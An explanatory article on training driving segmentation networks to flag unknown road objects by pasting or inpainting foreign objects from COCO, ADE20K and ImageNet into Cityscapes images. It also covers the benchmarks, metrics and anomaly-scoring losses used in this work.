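# Training driving perception models with pasted and inpainted synthetic outliers

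## Why are foreign objects inserted into road images for training?

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image one label from a fixed list of classes, such as road, building, car or person. Automated vehicles use it to turn a camera picture into a map of what lies ahead. When something outside the list appears, such as a sofa or a sheep on the road, the network still gives it one of those labels, often "road". One remedy is to insert foreign objects into the training images and train the network to mark them as unknown. Researchers copy these objects from other photographs or use a generative model to paint them in.

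Much of this work starts from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded it from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, and describe it in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. Annotators labelled 5,000 images in fine detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each. They used 30 classes. The benchmark scores only the 19 that are common enough, and these are the known classes in most of the studies below. The annotators labelled unclear regions "void", and both training and scoring skip them.

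### A closed list has no "none of these"

For each pixel the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the 19 logits into shares:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_19))

The shares are positive and add up to one, and the class with the largest share becomes the label. The largest share measures only how far that class's logit is above the others, so a pixel that matches no class well can still be labeled road with near certainty. Suppose an unfamiliar object produces a logit of 1 for road and −5 for each of the other eighteen classes (the numbers are invented). Road's share is then exp(6) / (exp(6) + 18), or about 96%, and it would be the same if every logit were 100 lower.

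Segmentation networks can confidently mislabel objects they were not trained to recognise. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, show a strong network labelling a tiger as a person with high confidence. Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, ran a network trained on Cityscapes on photographs of real objects lying in the street, and it frequently labelled them "road" with very high confidence. They attribute this to road filling so much of the training images that the network favours that label for whatever it finds there. For a car this is about the worst mistake possible, because the network's output shows road where there is an obstacle. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, give the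 example of a large rock or an animal in the middle of the road.

Adding classes to the list does not solve the problem. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, point out that every new class needs a large amount of labelled data and may even lower performance. New classes also keep turning up. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, describe a set of about 25,000 everyday scenes in which a single annotator outlined everything and invented class names as needed, with no fixed list. After more than 2,600 classes had been named, a new one still appeared about once in every 300 outlined objects.

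Researchers have therefore settled for a more modest goal, anomaly segmentation, which scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to an unknown object. A vehicle can brake for an object without identifying it. Inserting objects into training images is one approach to anomaly segmentation. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) addresses the same failure without changing the trained network or using any outlier data.

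### Outlier exposure

The simplest detector flags any pixel whose highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. Because the model's confidence is so high on unknown objects, this detector misses many of them. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) instead changed the training to lower the model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

Their networks for pictures classified whole images, not pixels. They took a trained classifier f with k classes and trained it further on two supplies of data: labelled images x of the known classes, and images x′ from a large and varied collection of other things. The training minimised

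average over known images of [−log f_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/k) Σ_c log f_c(x′)]

The term before the plus sign is the ordinary classification loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct class y a higher share. The second term is smallest when the network spreads its shares evenly, 1/k to each class. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count, and Hendrycks and his co-authors used 0.5 for images. Nobody can collect the unknown objects a network will meet in future, so the training outliers stand in for them. The approach assumes that what the network learns from these outliers will generalise to others, and the training outliers were kept separate from those in the tests.

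Anomaly segmentation later adopted two of the measures they reported. FPR95 is the share of known items that the detector flags when its threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of the outliers, so lower is better. Average precision (AP, also AUPRC) covers all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision (the fraction of flagged items that are outliers) against recall (the fraction of outliers that the detector flags), so higher is better. Random guessing gives an AP equal to the share of outliers in the test data, so an AP of 20% can be poor on one test set and respectable on another.

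With one outlier to every five known images, outlier exposure cut FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On Places365, a much larger collection of scenes, FPR95 fell from 63.5% to 28.2% and AP rose from 33.1% to 71.0%. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers in the same paper, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything new. A model trained on pasted objects might likewise learn to spot their telltale edges or colours rather than unfamiliar objects.

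### Why whole outlier images do not suit road scenes

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk applied the idea to segmentation, using images from COCO as outliers. COCO is a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, had crowd workers outline 2.5 million objects of 91 types in them, each with its own mask. Chan and colleagues removed small images and any that contained a Cityscapes class, which left 46,751. In every round of training, they mixed 297 of these, as whole images, into the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Detection improved clearly over the plain softmax threshold.

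But an outlier in a driving scene is a patch of an otherwise normal image, not a whole image as in classification. Tian and colleagues object to using whole COCO images as outliers for two reasons. The selected images mostly contain only outlier labels, which reduces training on them to a single-class problem and makes it unstable. Such images also lack the surrounding road, cars and buildings, which can harm the labelling of known classes. They add that real outliers are rare and appear among known objects, whereas this training presents them in large numbers.

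In an early experiment, reported in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) tested four kinds of detector, all trained with outliers, on two tasks: telling road scenes from whole photographs in another dataset, and finding animals pasted into road scenes. All four reached an AP of about 99% on the whole photographs but only 34% to 57% on the animals, although their training had included pasted content. Part of that gap comes from the metric. The whole-photograph test had about as many outlier pixels as known ones, so guessing would score about 50% there, and far less where one animal fills part of a frame. Still, a detector's success at rejecting whole foreign photographs is a poor guide to how well it finds a foreign object in a street.

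In *Neural Network Meta Classifier*, Runtas and Petković (2024) repeated the COCO training recipe with two subsets, one in which outlier pixels fill at most 20% of each image and one in which they fill at least 80%. They tested on Lost and Found, which shows real objects on real streets, and on Fishyscapes Static, which uses pasted objects.

| COCO images used as outliers | AP, Lost and Found | AP, Fishyscapes Static | FPR95, Lost and Found | FPR95, Fishyscapes Static |
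|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 25% | 35% | 19% |
| All | 75% | 64% | 15% | 17% |
| At most 20% outlier pixels | 78% | 73% | 9% | 12% |
| At least 80% outlier pixels | 48% | 25% | 13% | 31% |

Training on images crowded with outliers hardly changed AP. It raised false alarms on Fishyscapes Static but lowered FPR95 on Lost and Found. The numbers come from the best of many training runs, so they probably overstate how well all the trained variants perform. They also do not isolate the effect of a road setting, because no image in either subset was chosen for showing a road. Runtas and Petković suspect that clear outlines and space between objects make the difference, and they used pixel share only as a convenient way to select for them. The experiment supports using small, well-separated outliers, but the case for putting them on a road rests more on the arguments of Tian and his co-authors.

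Pasting cuts an object out of its photograph along its mask and copies it into a road scene. The known pixels keep their old labels and the unknown pixels get a new one, so a single training image contains both without further annotation. Zhang and colleagues name COCO and ADE20K as the popular sources of objects. Inpainting instead uses a generative model to fill a masked region of the road photograph with new content meant to fit its surroundings.

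Cityscapes already contains objects that belong to no scored class, and these could serve as training outliers. Chan and colleagues found that methods trained on them failed to generalise to other test sets, which they attributed to a lack of variety. Bevandić and colleagues avoided these objects because many of the pixels show known things.

### Test sets, real and synthetic

Four test sets recur in this literature, and Blum and his co-authors built two of them for Fishyscapes. For Fishyscapes Static, they created synthetic anomalies by pasting objects from Pascal VOC, an older general-purpose dataset, into real street images from the Cityscapes validation set. They used only classes absent from Cityscapes, such as cow, sofa and aeroplane. They adjusted the objects to match the look of Cityscapes and added artificial fog to some scenes.

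Fishyscapes Lost & Found contains only real images, taken from an older dataset of small road hazards. That dataset was filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, but in quieter places such as housing areas, industrial estates and large parking lots. Blum and colleagues labelled the backgrounds properly and removed the sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes has classes for both. They wanted real images partly to check whether methods were detecting image editing instead of the anomaly.

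In 2021 Chan, Lis and colleagues added two more sets of real photographs in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and kept the test labels private. Their anomaly track consists of web images with 26 types of foreign object, which may appear anywhere in the frame. Their obstacle track scores only the road surface and what lies on it, with 31 types of object and some scenes at night or in snow. Any object on the road counts as an obstacle, known or not, but the objects they chose are all foreign to Cityscapes.

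| Test set | Anomalies | Images (test / validation) | Outliers among scored pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | 1,000 / 30 | 2.4% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Real | 275 / 100 | 0.28% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Real | 100 / 10 | 14.4% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Real | 327 / 30 | 0.31% |

The last column is calculated from the pixel counts in the two benchmark papers (for Lost & Found, the counts for the validation images). Each value is also the AP that random guessing would get, so AP scores from the anomaly track and Lost & Found should not be compared directly.

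Training a detector to find unfamiliar objects such as sheep can make it worse at telling road from pavement, so most studies also report mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, the intersection over union is TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is the number of pixels the network correctly labels as that class divided by the number that carry the class in the prediction, the ground truth or both. mIoU is the mean of this value over the known classes. In experiments by Bevandić and colleagues, training with outliers lowered mIoU from 49.1% to between 42.7% and 47.4%, depending on the type of detector.

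Even a low FPR95 can mean many false positives. Fishyscapes images measure 2048 by 1024 pixels, according to the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023), which makes 2,097,152 pixels per image. If nearly all of them belong to known classes, an FPR95 of 5% means about 100,000 wrongly flagged pixels per image.

In the Lost & Found validation set, about 81% of pixels are known, 0.23% are outliers, and the rest are void. An average frame therefore has about 4,800 outlier pixels. The detector catches about 4,600 of them but also flags 85,000 known pixels, more than eighteen false pixels for each true one, even though its error rate looks excellent in a results table. The plain softmax threshold does much worse. Zhang and colleagues list its FPR95 as 40.59% and its AP as 4.59% on this benchmark, which means nearly 700,000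 false pixels per frame.

However, FPR95 would be the same whether the 85,000 pixels were one misjudged hedge or hundreds of specks scattered across the road. Chan, Lis and colleagues therefore also score connected regions, so that a small obstacle far ahead still counts when there is a large one close by.

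## How is an object cut from one dataset and pasted into a road scene?

The earliest pasted outliers in this line of work were rectangular patches. In 2019 Bevandić and colleagues took them from ImageNet-1k, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Many of these photographs come with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the labelled object. The researchers shrank the contents of the box to 5% of the road image and pasted them at a random spot. They labelled the whole rectangle as unknown, including any background around the object, such as the grass around a dog. They then cropped the road image to 512 by 512 pixels, so some crops missed the patch and showed only known classes. In *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021), Di Biase, Blum and colleagues count this group among the first to use outlier exposure for per-pixel prediction.

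The group first trained without pasting, on whole road images and whole ImageNet images. These networks did well on test images that were entirely known or entirely foreign, but badly on mixtures. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021) measured the difference in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*. A detector trained on whole images reached an average precision (AP) of 98.9% at telling road scenes from foreign photographs, but only 3.5% at finding animals pasted into road scenes. A plain softmax threshold, with no outliers in training, reached 5.0% on the animals. Adding pasted patches to the training raised AP on the animals to 34.9% and barely changed the score on whole photographs. The test animals were also pasted, so part of that gain may come from the network learning to detect pasting.

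Patch size matters too. To catch smaller objects, some models in the 2021 experiments trained with patches of random size, from 0.1% to 10% of the road image, instead of a fixed 5%. On the real hazards of the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set, this raised AP from 25.4% to 36.9% and cut FPR95 from 90% to 20%. Models trained with the fixed size might miss small objects because, if that 5% refers to area, it equals about 105,000 pixels in a Fishyscapes frame, more than twenty times the roughly 4,800 outlier pixels in an average frame of that set.

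Chan and colleagues went back to using whole images when they trained with COCO. Each image had to be at least 480 pixels on each side, the same size as their training crops. Over four rounds, they used at most 1,188 of the 46,751 photographs in their pool, whereas Bevandić and her co-authors had gone through 544,546 ImageNet bounding boxes several times.

Tian and colleagues then combined COCO with pasting in a procedure called AnomalyMix. They did so because, with whole COCO images, the outlier part of the training has only one class to learn and the object has no street around it. AnomalyMix extends CutMix and CutPaste, two earlier techniques that paste pieces of one image into another. COCO's masks make it possible to cut out an object without its old background, which the ImageNet patches had included. Because each object can be resized and pasted anywhere, a small set of cut-outs yields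 a practically endless number of different training images.

ADE20K works as a source in the same way. In *DenseHybrid*, Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022) pasted ADE20K objects over road images and fine-tuned their networks on the result for ten rounds. The road images came from Cityscapes alone for the Fishyscapes tests, and from Cityscapes, Vistas and WildDash 2 for SegmentMeIfYouCan. ADE20K offers a wide range of classes, including furniture, but anyone using it first has to filter out the masks of roads, cars and buildings.

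This method is still in use. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (2024) uses a modified AnomalyMix with COCO objects, and Yan and Elger (2026) describe pasting objects from COCO or ADE20K onto Cityscapes as a common strategy.

### The procedure

Reduced to its steps, pasting with masks goes like this:

1. Go through the classes of the source dataset and strike out every class that the road model already knows, along with any that appear among the test anomalies.
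2. Pick an object from a remaining class, together with its mask. Reject it if something else hides part of it.
3. Choose a size and a position, usually at random, and scale the object and its mask together.
4. Copy the object's pixels over the road image wherever the mask is 1.
5. In the label map, overwrite the same pixels with "unknown" and leave the others alone.
6. Do this for a set share of the training images and use the rest unaltered.

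Researchers differ in how strictly they exclude known classes. Tian and colleagues used only COCO images without any Cityscapes object, and also excluded images showing objects from their validation and test sets. In *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe selecting objects by category, blending COCO classes that Cityscapes lacks into its 2,975 training images. That should be enough if the masks are accurate, because a cut-out suitcase won't include the person standing next to it. Neither rule removes everything that resembles a test object. Chan and colleagues mention that their COCO pool includes cats, which look somewhat like the dogs in their test data.

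Surprisingly few source classes are enough. Tian and colleagues repeated their training with outliers from 1% to 75% of COCO's 80 classes, averaging six runs at each level. The lowest level was a single class, and the classes drawn included dining tables and clocks, which are unlikely road hazards.

| Share of COCO classes | AP, Fishyscapes Lost & Found | AP, Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (one class) | 53.6 ± 3.7% | 85.8 ± 1.0% |
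| 10% | 55.1 ± 3.0% | 91.4 ± 1.3% |
| 75% | 57.9 ± 2.8% | 91.9 ± 0.6% |

On the real objects in Lost & Found, the gain from increasing the number of outlier classes from one to sixty is only slightly larger than the spread between runs. Tian and his co-authors take this to mean that the outlier classes need not be chosen carefully. This fits poorly with Chan and colleagues' explanation that Cityscapes' own unlabelled objects failed because they lacked variety, since a single class of clocks has little variety either. However, the two experiments differ in more than their outliers, since Tian's group retrained only the last block of the network. Another possibility is that the network learned to recognise the pasting, whatever the object, which would also require few classes.

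Zhang and colleagues use only COCO objects that nothing else hides, because a partly hidden object, such as a sofa with a person-shaped gap, would teach the network an odd outline. They adapt the object's style to that of the street images, then paste it at a random position, which can be in the sky as easily as on the road. Other refinements tie the object's size to its distance from the camera.

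The mixing rate is mostly low. Zhang and colleagues set the probability of pasting at 0.1, or about 298 of the 2,975 Cityscapes images per round, close to the 297 COCO photographs in Chan's work. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) reports using objects from 300 randomly sampled COCO images, with a probability of 0.2 for choosing an outlier in a training batch.

| Study | Source | What the network sees as unknown | Amount |
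|---|---|---|---|
| Bevandić and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet-1k | Box patches at 5% of the road image, and whole boxes | About as many ImageNet images as road images |
| Bevandić and colleagues, 2021 | ImageNet-1k | The same, with patches at 5% or at a random 0.1–10% | The same, with a patch in every road image |
| Chan and colleagues | COCO | Objects in whole photographs | 297 per 2,975 road images |
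| Tian and colleagues | COCO | Objects cut out by mask | Objects from 297 photographs |
| *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* | COCO | Objects cut out by mask | Probability 0.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | COCO | Unhidden objects cut out by mask | Probability 0.1 |

Training sets with similar numbers of outlier images can contain very different numbers of unknown pixels. If one frame in ten has a pasted object that covers 5% of it, 0.5% of all training pixels are unknown. Using whole COCO photographs at Chan's ratio could raise that share to as much as 9%, depending on how much of each photograph the labelled objects fill. The share in Lost & Found is 0.28%, so pasting comes much closer to the rarity that Tian et al. wanted to reproduce.

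### What happens at the edge

The copying itself is one line of arithmetic. *FlowCLAS* (2024), a method that also trains on pasted objects, states it for a randomly scaled and randomly placed object. In slightly simpler notation it reads

x′ = m · o + (1 − m) · x

Here x is the road image, o is the object's photograph after scaling and shifting, m is the mask in the same position, and x′ is the result. The calculation runs separately for every pixel and colour channel. With a binary mask, m is either 0 or 1, so each pixel of the result comes entirely from either x or o.

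In this example, a row of six pixels crosses the left edge of a dark sofa. The brightness values are invented, on a scale from 0 to 255. The sofa has a brightness of 40 and was photographed in front of a white wall with a brightness of 220. The road it is pasted onto has a brightness of 100.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road image x | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
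| Sofa photograph o | 220 | 220 | 220 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hard mask m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result, hard mask | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Smoothed mask m | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Result, smoothed mask | 100 | 100 | 140 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

With the hard mask, the pixel value drops by 60 between adjacent pixels. Cameras seldom record such a sharp change, because the lens and sensor mix light from both sides of a boundary. The edge is therefore an insertion artifact, and smoothing the mask seems like the obvious fix.

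In the table, smoothing replaces each mask value with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Pixel 3 becomes 1/3 · 220 + 2/3 · 100 = 140, and pixel 4 becomes 2/3 · 40 + 1/3 · 100 = 60. This makes the edge worse, because a bright line now runs between road and sofa, followed by a drop of 80. The smoothed mask reaches slightly beyond the object's outline, where the pixels still show the old background, in this case the wall. Painting over the wall next to the sofa with the sofa's colour before blending fixes this. Pixel 3 then becomes 80, and the row reads 100, 100, 80, 60, 40, 40, an even slope in steps of 20.

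A hard mask that is one pixel too wide has a similar effect. Pixel 3 is then copied unchanged from the sofa photograph, so a strip of white wall with a pixel value of 220 separates the road from the sofa.

Smoothing also makes some labels ambiguous. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* labels COCO pixels as 1 and Cityscapes pixels as 0, which is clear as long as each pixel comes from only one dataset. Pixel 3 in the smoothed row is one third wall and two thirds road. With a cut-off at one half, it would keep its road label although its brightness has changed by 40. Marking such pixels as void would exclude them from training, but the network would then learn nothing about the boundary.

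### Wrong labels

Pasting produces some wrong labels, partly because the foreign images contain known classes. ImageNet-1k has classes for cabs and streetcars, both of which Cityscapes covers, and its photographs often have buildings and vegetation in the background. When a pasted patch includes part of a house, the network learns to treat that part as unknown.

Bevandić and colleagues accepted this noise and tried to limit its effect. They used only the contents of the bounding boxes, which have less background than the full pictures, and they filled each training batch with about equal numbers of road images and ImageNet images. If, hypothetically, buildings filled 20% of the pixels in road images and 2% of those in ImageNet boxes, equal numbers of images of equal size would provide ten correctly labelled building pixels for every wrong one. Vistas, their main source of road images, has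 about 20,000 pictures, so simply pooling the two collections would have given 27 ImageNet boxes for every road image. With the same hypothetical percentages, the wrong building pixels would then have outnumbered the correct ones by more than two to one.

Cutting objects out by their masks removes most of this background, but it doesn't determine where a known class ends. Bevandić and colleagues note, in discussing how to build test sets, that trains resemble buses and that rickshaws resemble cars and motorcycles. The same difficulty arises in choosing source classes. Pasting in an object that looks much like a car and labeling it "unknown" can make the network less confident about real cars.

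Masks are also imprecise. A bounding box is a crude mask, and even a careful outline can include the floor between the legs of a chair. These errors matter most for small objects. If a mask is one pixel too wide on every side of a square object of 70 by 70 pixels, which is close to the average outlier area in a Lost & Found frame, it adds 284 wrong pixels, or 6% of the object's area. For an object of 320 by 320 pixels, the same error adds just over 1%.

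Road images also contain unlabelled pixels. A suitcase on the pavement in a Cityscapes photograph counts as void, so the network gets no label for it, while a suitcase pasted from COCO into the same street is labelled "unknown". The 2021 detector from Bevandić's group never trained on void pixels, yet it flagged some void regions in Lost & Found as anomalies, including the visible part of the recording car. The benchmark skips those pixels, so the mistake doesn't affect the score, but a vehicle that relied on the detector would register an unknown object in every frame.

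With void regions left out, the unknown pixels in the altered street images are exactly the pasted ones. The network therefore never trains on a foreign object that was already in the original photo, or on a pasted car that is still labeled as a car.

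## How does training turn inserted pixels into an anomaly score?

Training on inserted objects uses the same kind of objective as outlier exposure, but averaged over pixels instead of whole images:

L = average over known pixels of ℓ_in + λ · average over unknown pixels of ℓ_out

The first term is usually the ordinary segmentation loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax share of the correct class y. The methods vary mainly in the second term, which makes the outputs at unknown pixels differ from those at known pixels. Most methods start from a network that already segments streets well and train it further for a few rounds.

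Chan and colleagues weight the known term by 1 − λ and the outlier term by λ. For one network they set λ to 0.9, so the outlier term counts nine times as much. Zhang and colleagues use weights of 0.05 and 0.01. These values can't be compared directly because the losses have different scales, but the effect of changing the weight is clear within one method. When Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022) raised theirs from 0.05 to 0.15 in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, the number of wrongly flagged pixels in an average Cityscapes image rose from about 4,400 to 19,800 at a fixed threshold.

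The trained network also needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns its outputs at a pixel into one anomaly score.

### Evening out the class shares

Chan and colleagues use the softmax entropy as their score:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The entropy of a pixel's class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. For 19 classes, the maximum is 2.94. Dividing the entropy by this maximum gives a score between 0 and 1.

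Their outlier loss is the one Hendrycks and colleagues used for whole images, applied to every outlier pixel:

ℓ_out = −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c

The loss is lowest when the entropy is highest, and its derivative with respect to the logit z_c is p_c − 1/C. A training step therefore lowers the logit of any class whose probability is above 1/C and raises the others. The derivatives sum to zero, so the loss pulls the logits together without pushing their average up or down.

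Tian and colleagues object that uncertainty is different from novelty. A network is uncertain about a pixel on the border between road and pavement even though both classes are known, but it may confidently label an unknown object that lies far from any such border. They also warn that training the network to be uncertain about outliers can make it less certain about known classes.

### Lowering the logits

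Their alternative is the free energy, which measures the overall level that softmax discards:

E = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

The largest logit dominates the sum, so E is close to the negative of that logit. E is very negative when any class has a high logit, and rises when none does. To raise E, a training step lowers each logit in proportion to its share p_c, so the largest logit falls the most and no logit rises.

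The following example uses invented logits for a network with three classes (road, car and person). The last two rows show where gradient descent would take the outlier's logits if it could adjust them directly. The energy training stops when E reaches about zero. In a real network all pixels share the same weights, so training on outliers also affects known pixels. The example assumes that the clear road pixel loses one unit as a result and the border pixel doesn't change.

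| Pixel | Logits (road, car, person) | Shares | Entropy H | Free energy E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, before training | 8, 0, 0 | 99.9%, 0.03%, 0.03% | 0.006 | −8.0 |
| Clear road, after training | 7, 0, 0 | 99.8%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.015 | −7.0 |
| Border of road and car, before and after | 3, 3, 0 | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.79 | −3.7 |
| Outlier, before training | 6, 0, 0 | 99.5%, 0.25%, 0.25% | 0.035 | −6.0 |
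| Outlier, after entropy training | 2, 2, 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 | −3.1 |
| Outlier, after energy training | −0.9, −1.2, −1.2 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.09 | 0.0 |

For the untrained outlier, the exponentials add up to 403.4 + 1 + 1 = 405.4. Road's share is 403.4 / 405.4, or 99.5%, and E is −log 405.4 = −6.0. The entropy is −(0.995 · log 0.995 + 2 · 0.0025 · log 0.0025), which is about 0.035.

Before training, the outlier pixel already has higher entropy and free energy than the clear road pixel. But the border pixel scores higher still, so any threshold low enough to catch the outlier also flags the border. Entropy training raises the outlier's entropy well above the border's, but its free energy ends up only slightly above the border's. Energy training separates the outlier from the border on both measures, because it lowers the outlier's largest logit until it is close to the others and then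 lowers them all.

Tian and colleagues call their method pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning (PEBAL). It has two energy losses with a margin, one for known pixels and one for outliers:

known: (max(0, E + 12))²  outlier: (max(0, −6 − E))²

The first loss term is zero once a known pixel's energy is below −12, and the second is zero once an outlier pixel's energy is above −6. Together, they push the energies of known and outlier pixels at least six units apart.

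PEBAL also adds an extra output class for anomalies, with share p_A. The loss for this class comes from abstention learning, in which a classifier may decline to answer at a price:

−log(p_y + p_A / a), with a = E²

The paper prints this formula with logits, but those can be negative, so it makes sense only with softmax shares. The abstention penalty a varies from pixel to pixel. Suppose a known pixel gives half its share to the correct class and half to the anomaly class. At an energy of −12 the penalty is 144 and the loss is 0.686, close to the 0.693 it would be if the anomaly share didn't count at all. At an energy of −2 the penalty is only 4, and the loss falls to 0.47. The penalty for abstaining is therefore larger where the network recognises something than where it doesn't. Two small additional terms encourage similar energies in neighbouring pixels and keep anomalies sparse.

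At test time, Tian and colleagues use the free energy as the anomaly score, not the output of the extra abstention class, and slightly blur the score map. Zhang and colleagues found that PEBAL assigned a dummy person and a rubbish bin to that class but was inconsistent on boxes and a white stick. The class still helps during training. On the Lost and Found test set, the energy losses alone gave an AP of 70.2%, abstention with a fixed penalty gave 72.7%, and combining them gave 77.2%.

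Liu and colleagues drop the margins and use max(0, −E) on outlier pixels only, which pushes the energy of those pixels up until it reaches zero. They argue that the margins are hard to tune and that known pixels are so numerous that the margin losses converge poorly on outliers. The first reason is weak, at least on Lost and Found, where AP stayed between 76.9% and 78.3% when Tian's group varied both margins over a wide range. The second has better support. With everything else in Liu's network unchanged, switching from the margin losses to the simpler one raised AP from 71.4% to 92.4% on the obstacle track's 30 validation images, which mostly show small objects, but lowered it by one point on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static.

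### Adding a known/unknown head

The most direct approach is to train a small extra output, or head, to tell known pixels from unknown ones. In DenseHybrid, Grcić and colleagues combine such a head with the free energy. The head takes the features from which the network computes its logits and returns u, the probability that the pixel is an outlier. The score is

s = log u + E

The derivation treats exp(z_c) as an unnormalised likelihood of seeing this piece of the image together with class c. Summing over all classes gives the likelihood of the piece itself, up to a constant, and E is the negative logarithm of that sum. A pixel scores high if the head rates it as foreign and the class logits give it a low likelihood.

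The losses are

known: −log p_y − log(1 − u)  outlier: β(−log u − E)

Here β has the same role as λ. Known pixels have no separate energy term, because the ordinary loss already raises the logit of the correct class. The energy term for outlier pixels has no cutoff, unlike the versions from Tian's and Liu's groups, so lowering their logits always reduces it further.

Grcić and his co-authors combine a head trained to separate known pixels from training outliers with a likelihood model, because the two fail differently. The head can misjudge anything that resembles neither known pixels nor training outliers. The likelihood model tends to spread probability too widely and may rate an unknown object as plausible. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set, the head alone reached an AP of 42.9%, the likelihood model's energy alone 60.5%, and the combination 63.8%. The 3.3-point gain from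 adding the head to the energy is about the size of the variation between results (2.6 to 2.9 points), so most of the combination's performance comes from the energy.

### Treating each class separately

Softmax makes the classes compete, so one of them always leads. Zhang and colleagues instead turn each logit into a separate yes-or-no decision using the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The correct answer for an unknown object is then "no" for every class. Their loss for an outlier pixel covers only the K largest logits:

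ℓ_out = (1/K) Σ_(top K) −log σ(−s · z_c)

With K set to 5 and the slope s set to 2, the loss pushes a logit of 6 down twice as hard as a logit of 0, and barely pushes a logit of −3. It therefore acts mainly on classes whose logits are still high on the object, typically road. Applying the loss to all classes lowered AP on Lost & Found from 67.4% to 52.2% when the largest logit served as the score.

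Zhang's group also tried scoring pixels by the gap between the largest and smallest logits. A small gap indicates an unknown object. The idea is that a border pixel has no very high logit but still has some very low ones, because the network has firmly ruled out most classes. In the three-class example, the gap is 3 for the border pixel and at most 0.3 for the trained outlier. The gap score gave fewer false alarms than the largest-logit score on Lost & Found, but more on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 web photographs that differ more from Cityscapes.

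Mask-based networks make such yes-or-no decisions almost by design. Mask2Former predicts a fixed number of regions, each with a mask and a set of class shares. The score for class c at a pixel is a sum of votes,

V_c = Σ_n P_(n,c) · M_n

where M_n is the degree to which the pixel belongs to region n and P_(n,c) is that region's share for class c. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that most region predictors specialise in a single class and can segment it without the others. They define an outlier as a pixel that every class rejects:

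RbA = −Σ_c tanh(V_c)

Summing the votes over all classes helps keep borders between classes from looking like outliers. A pixel with a single vote of 0.9 for road gets an RbA of −0.72, while a border pixel with votes of 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement gets −0.92, which makes it look even less like an outlier. If only the largest vote counted, the border pixel would look more like an outlier than the road pixel.

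"RbA: Segmenting Unknown Regions Rejected by All" pastes COCO objects into Cityscapes images for training and adds a loss of (max(0, α − RbA))² for each outlier pixel, with α = 5. Because RbA never exceeds zero, it never reaches the margin α, and the loss keeps pushing all class scores at those pixels toward zero. That may explain why the paper reports that any positive α works well.

Mask2Anomaly, the network in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, uses a contrastive loss to widen the margin between anomalies and known classes. A separate refinement step removes false positives. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) builds on an earlier mask-based network and adds MaskCLIP, a segmentation model that links images with text.

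### How much of the network to train

Training the whole network lets the outlier loss change every layer, which can damage what the network has already learned. For example, Liu and colleagues note that pixels from less common classes, such as fence or pavement, can be misclassified as road. Training only the last layers leaves most of the network unchanged. Zhang's group prefers this partly because other perception tasks in a vehicle may share the earlier layers, known as the backbone. It is also faster. PEBAL trains 1.3 million parameters at about 12 minutes per round, compared with 137 million and 26 minutes for Chan's method on the same hardware.

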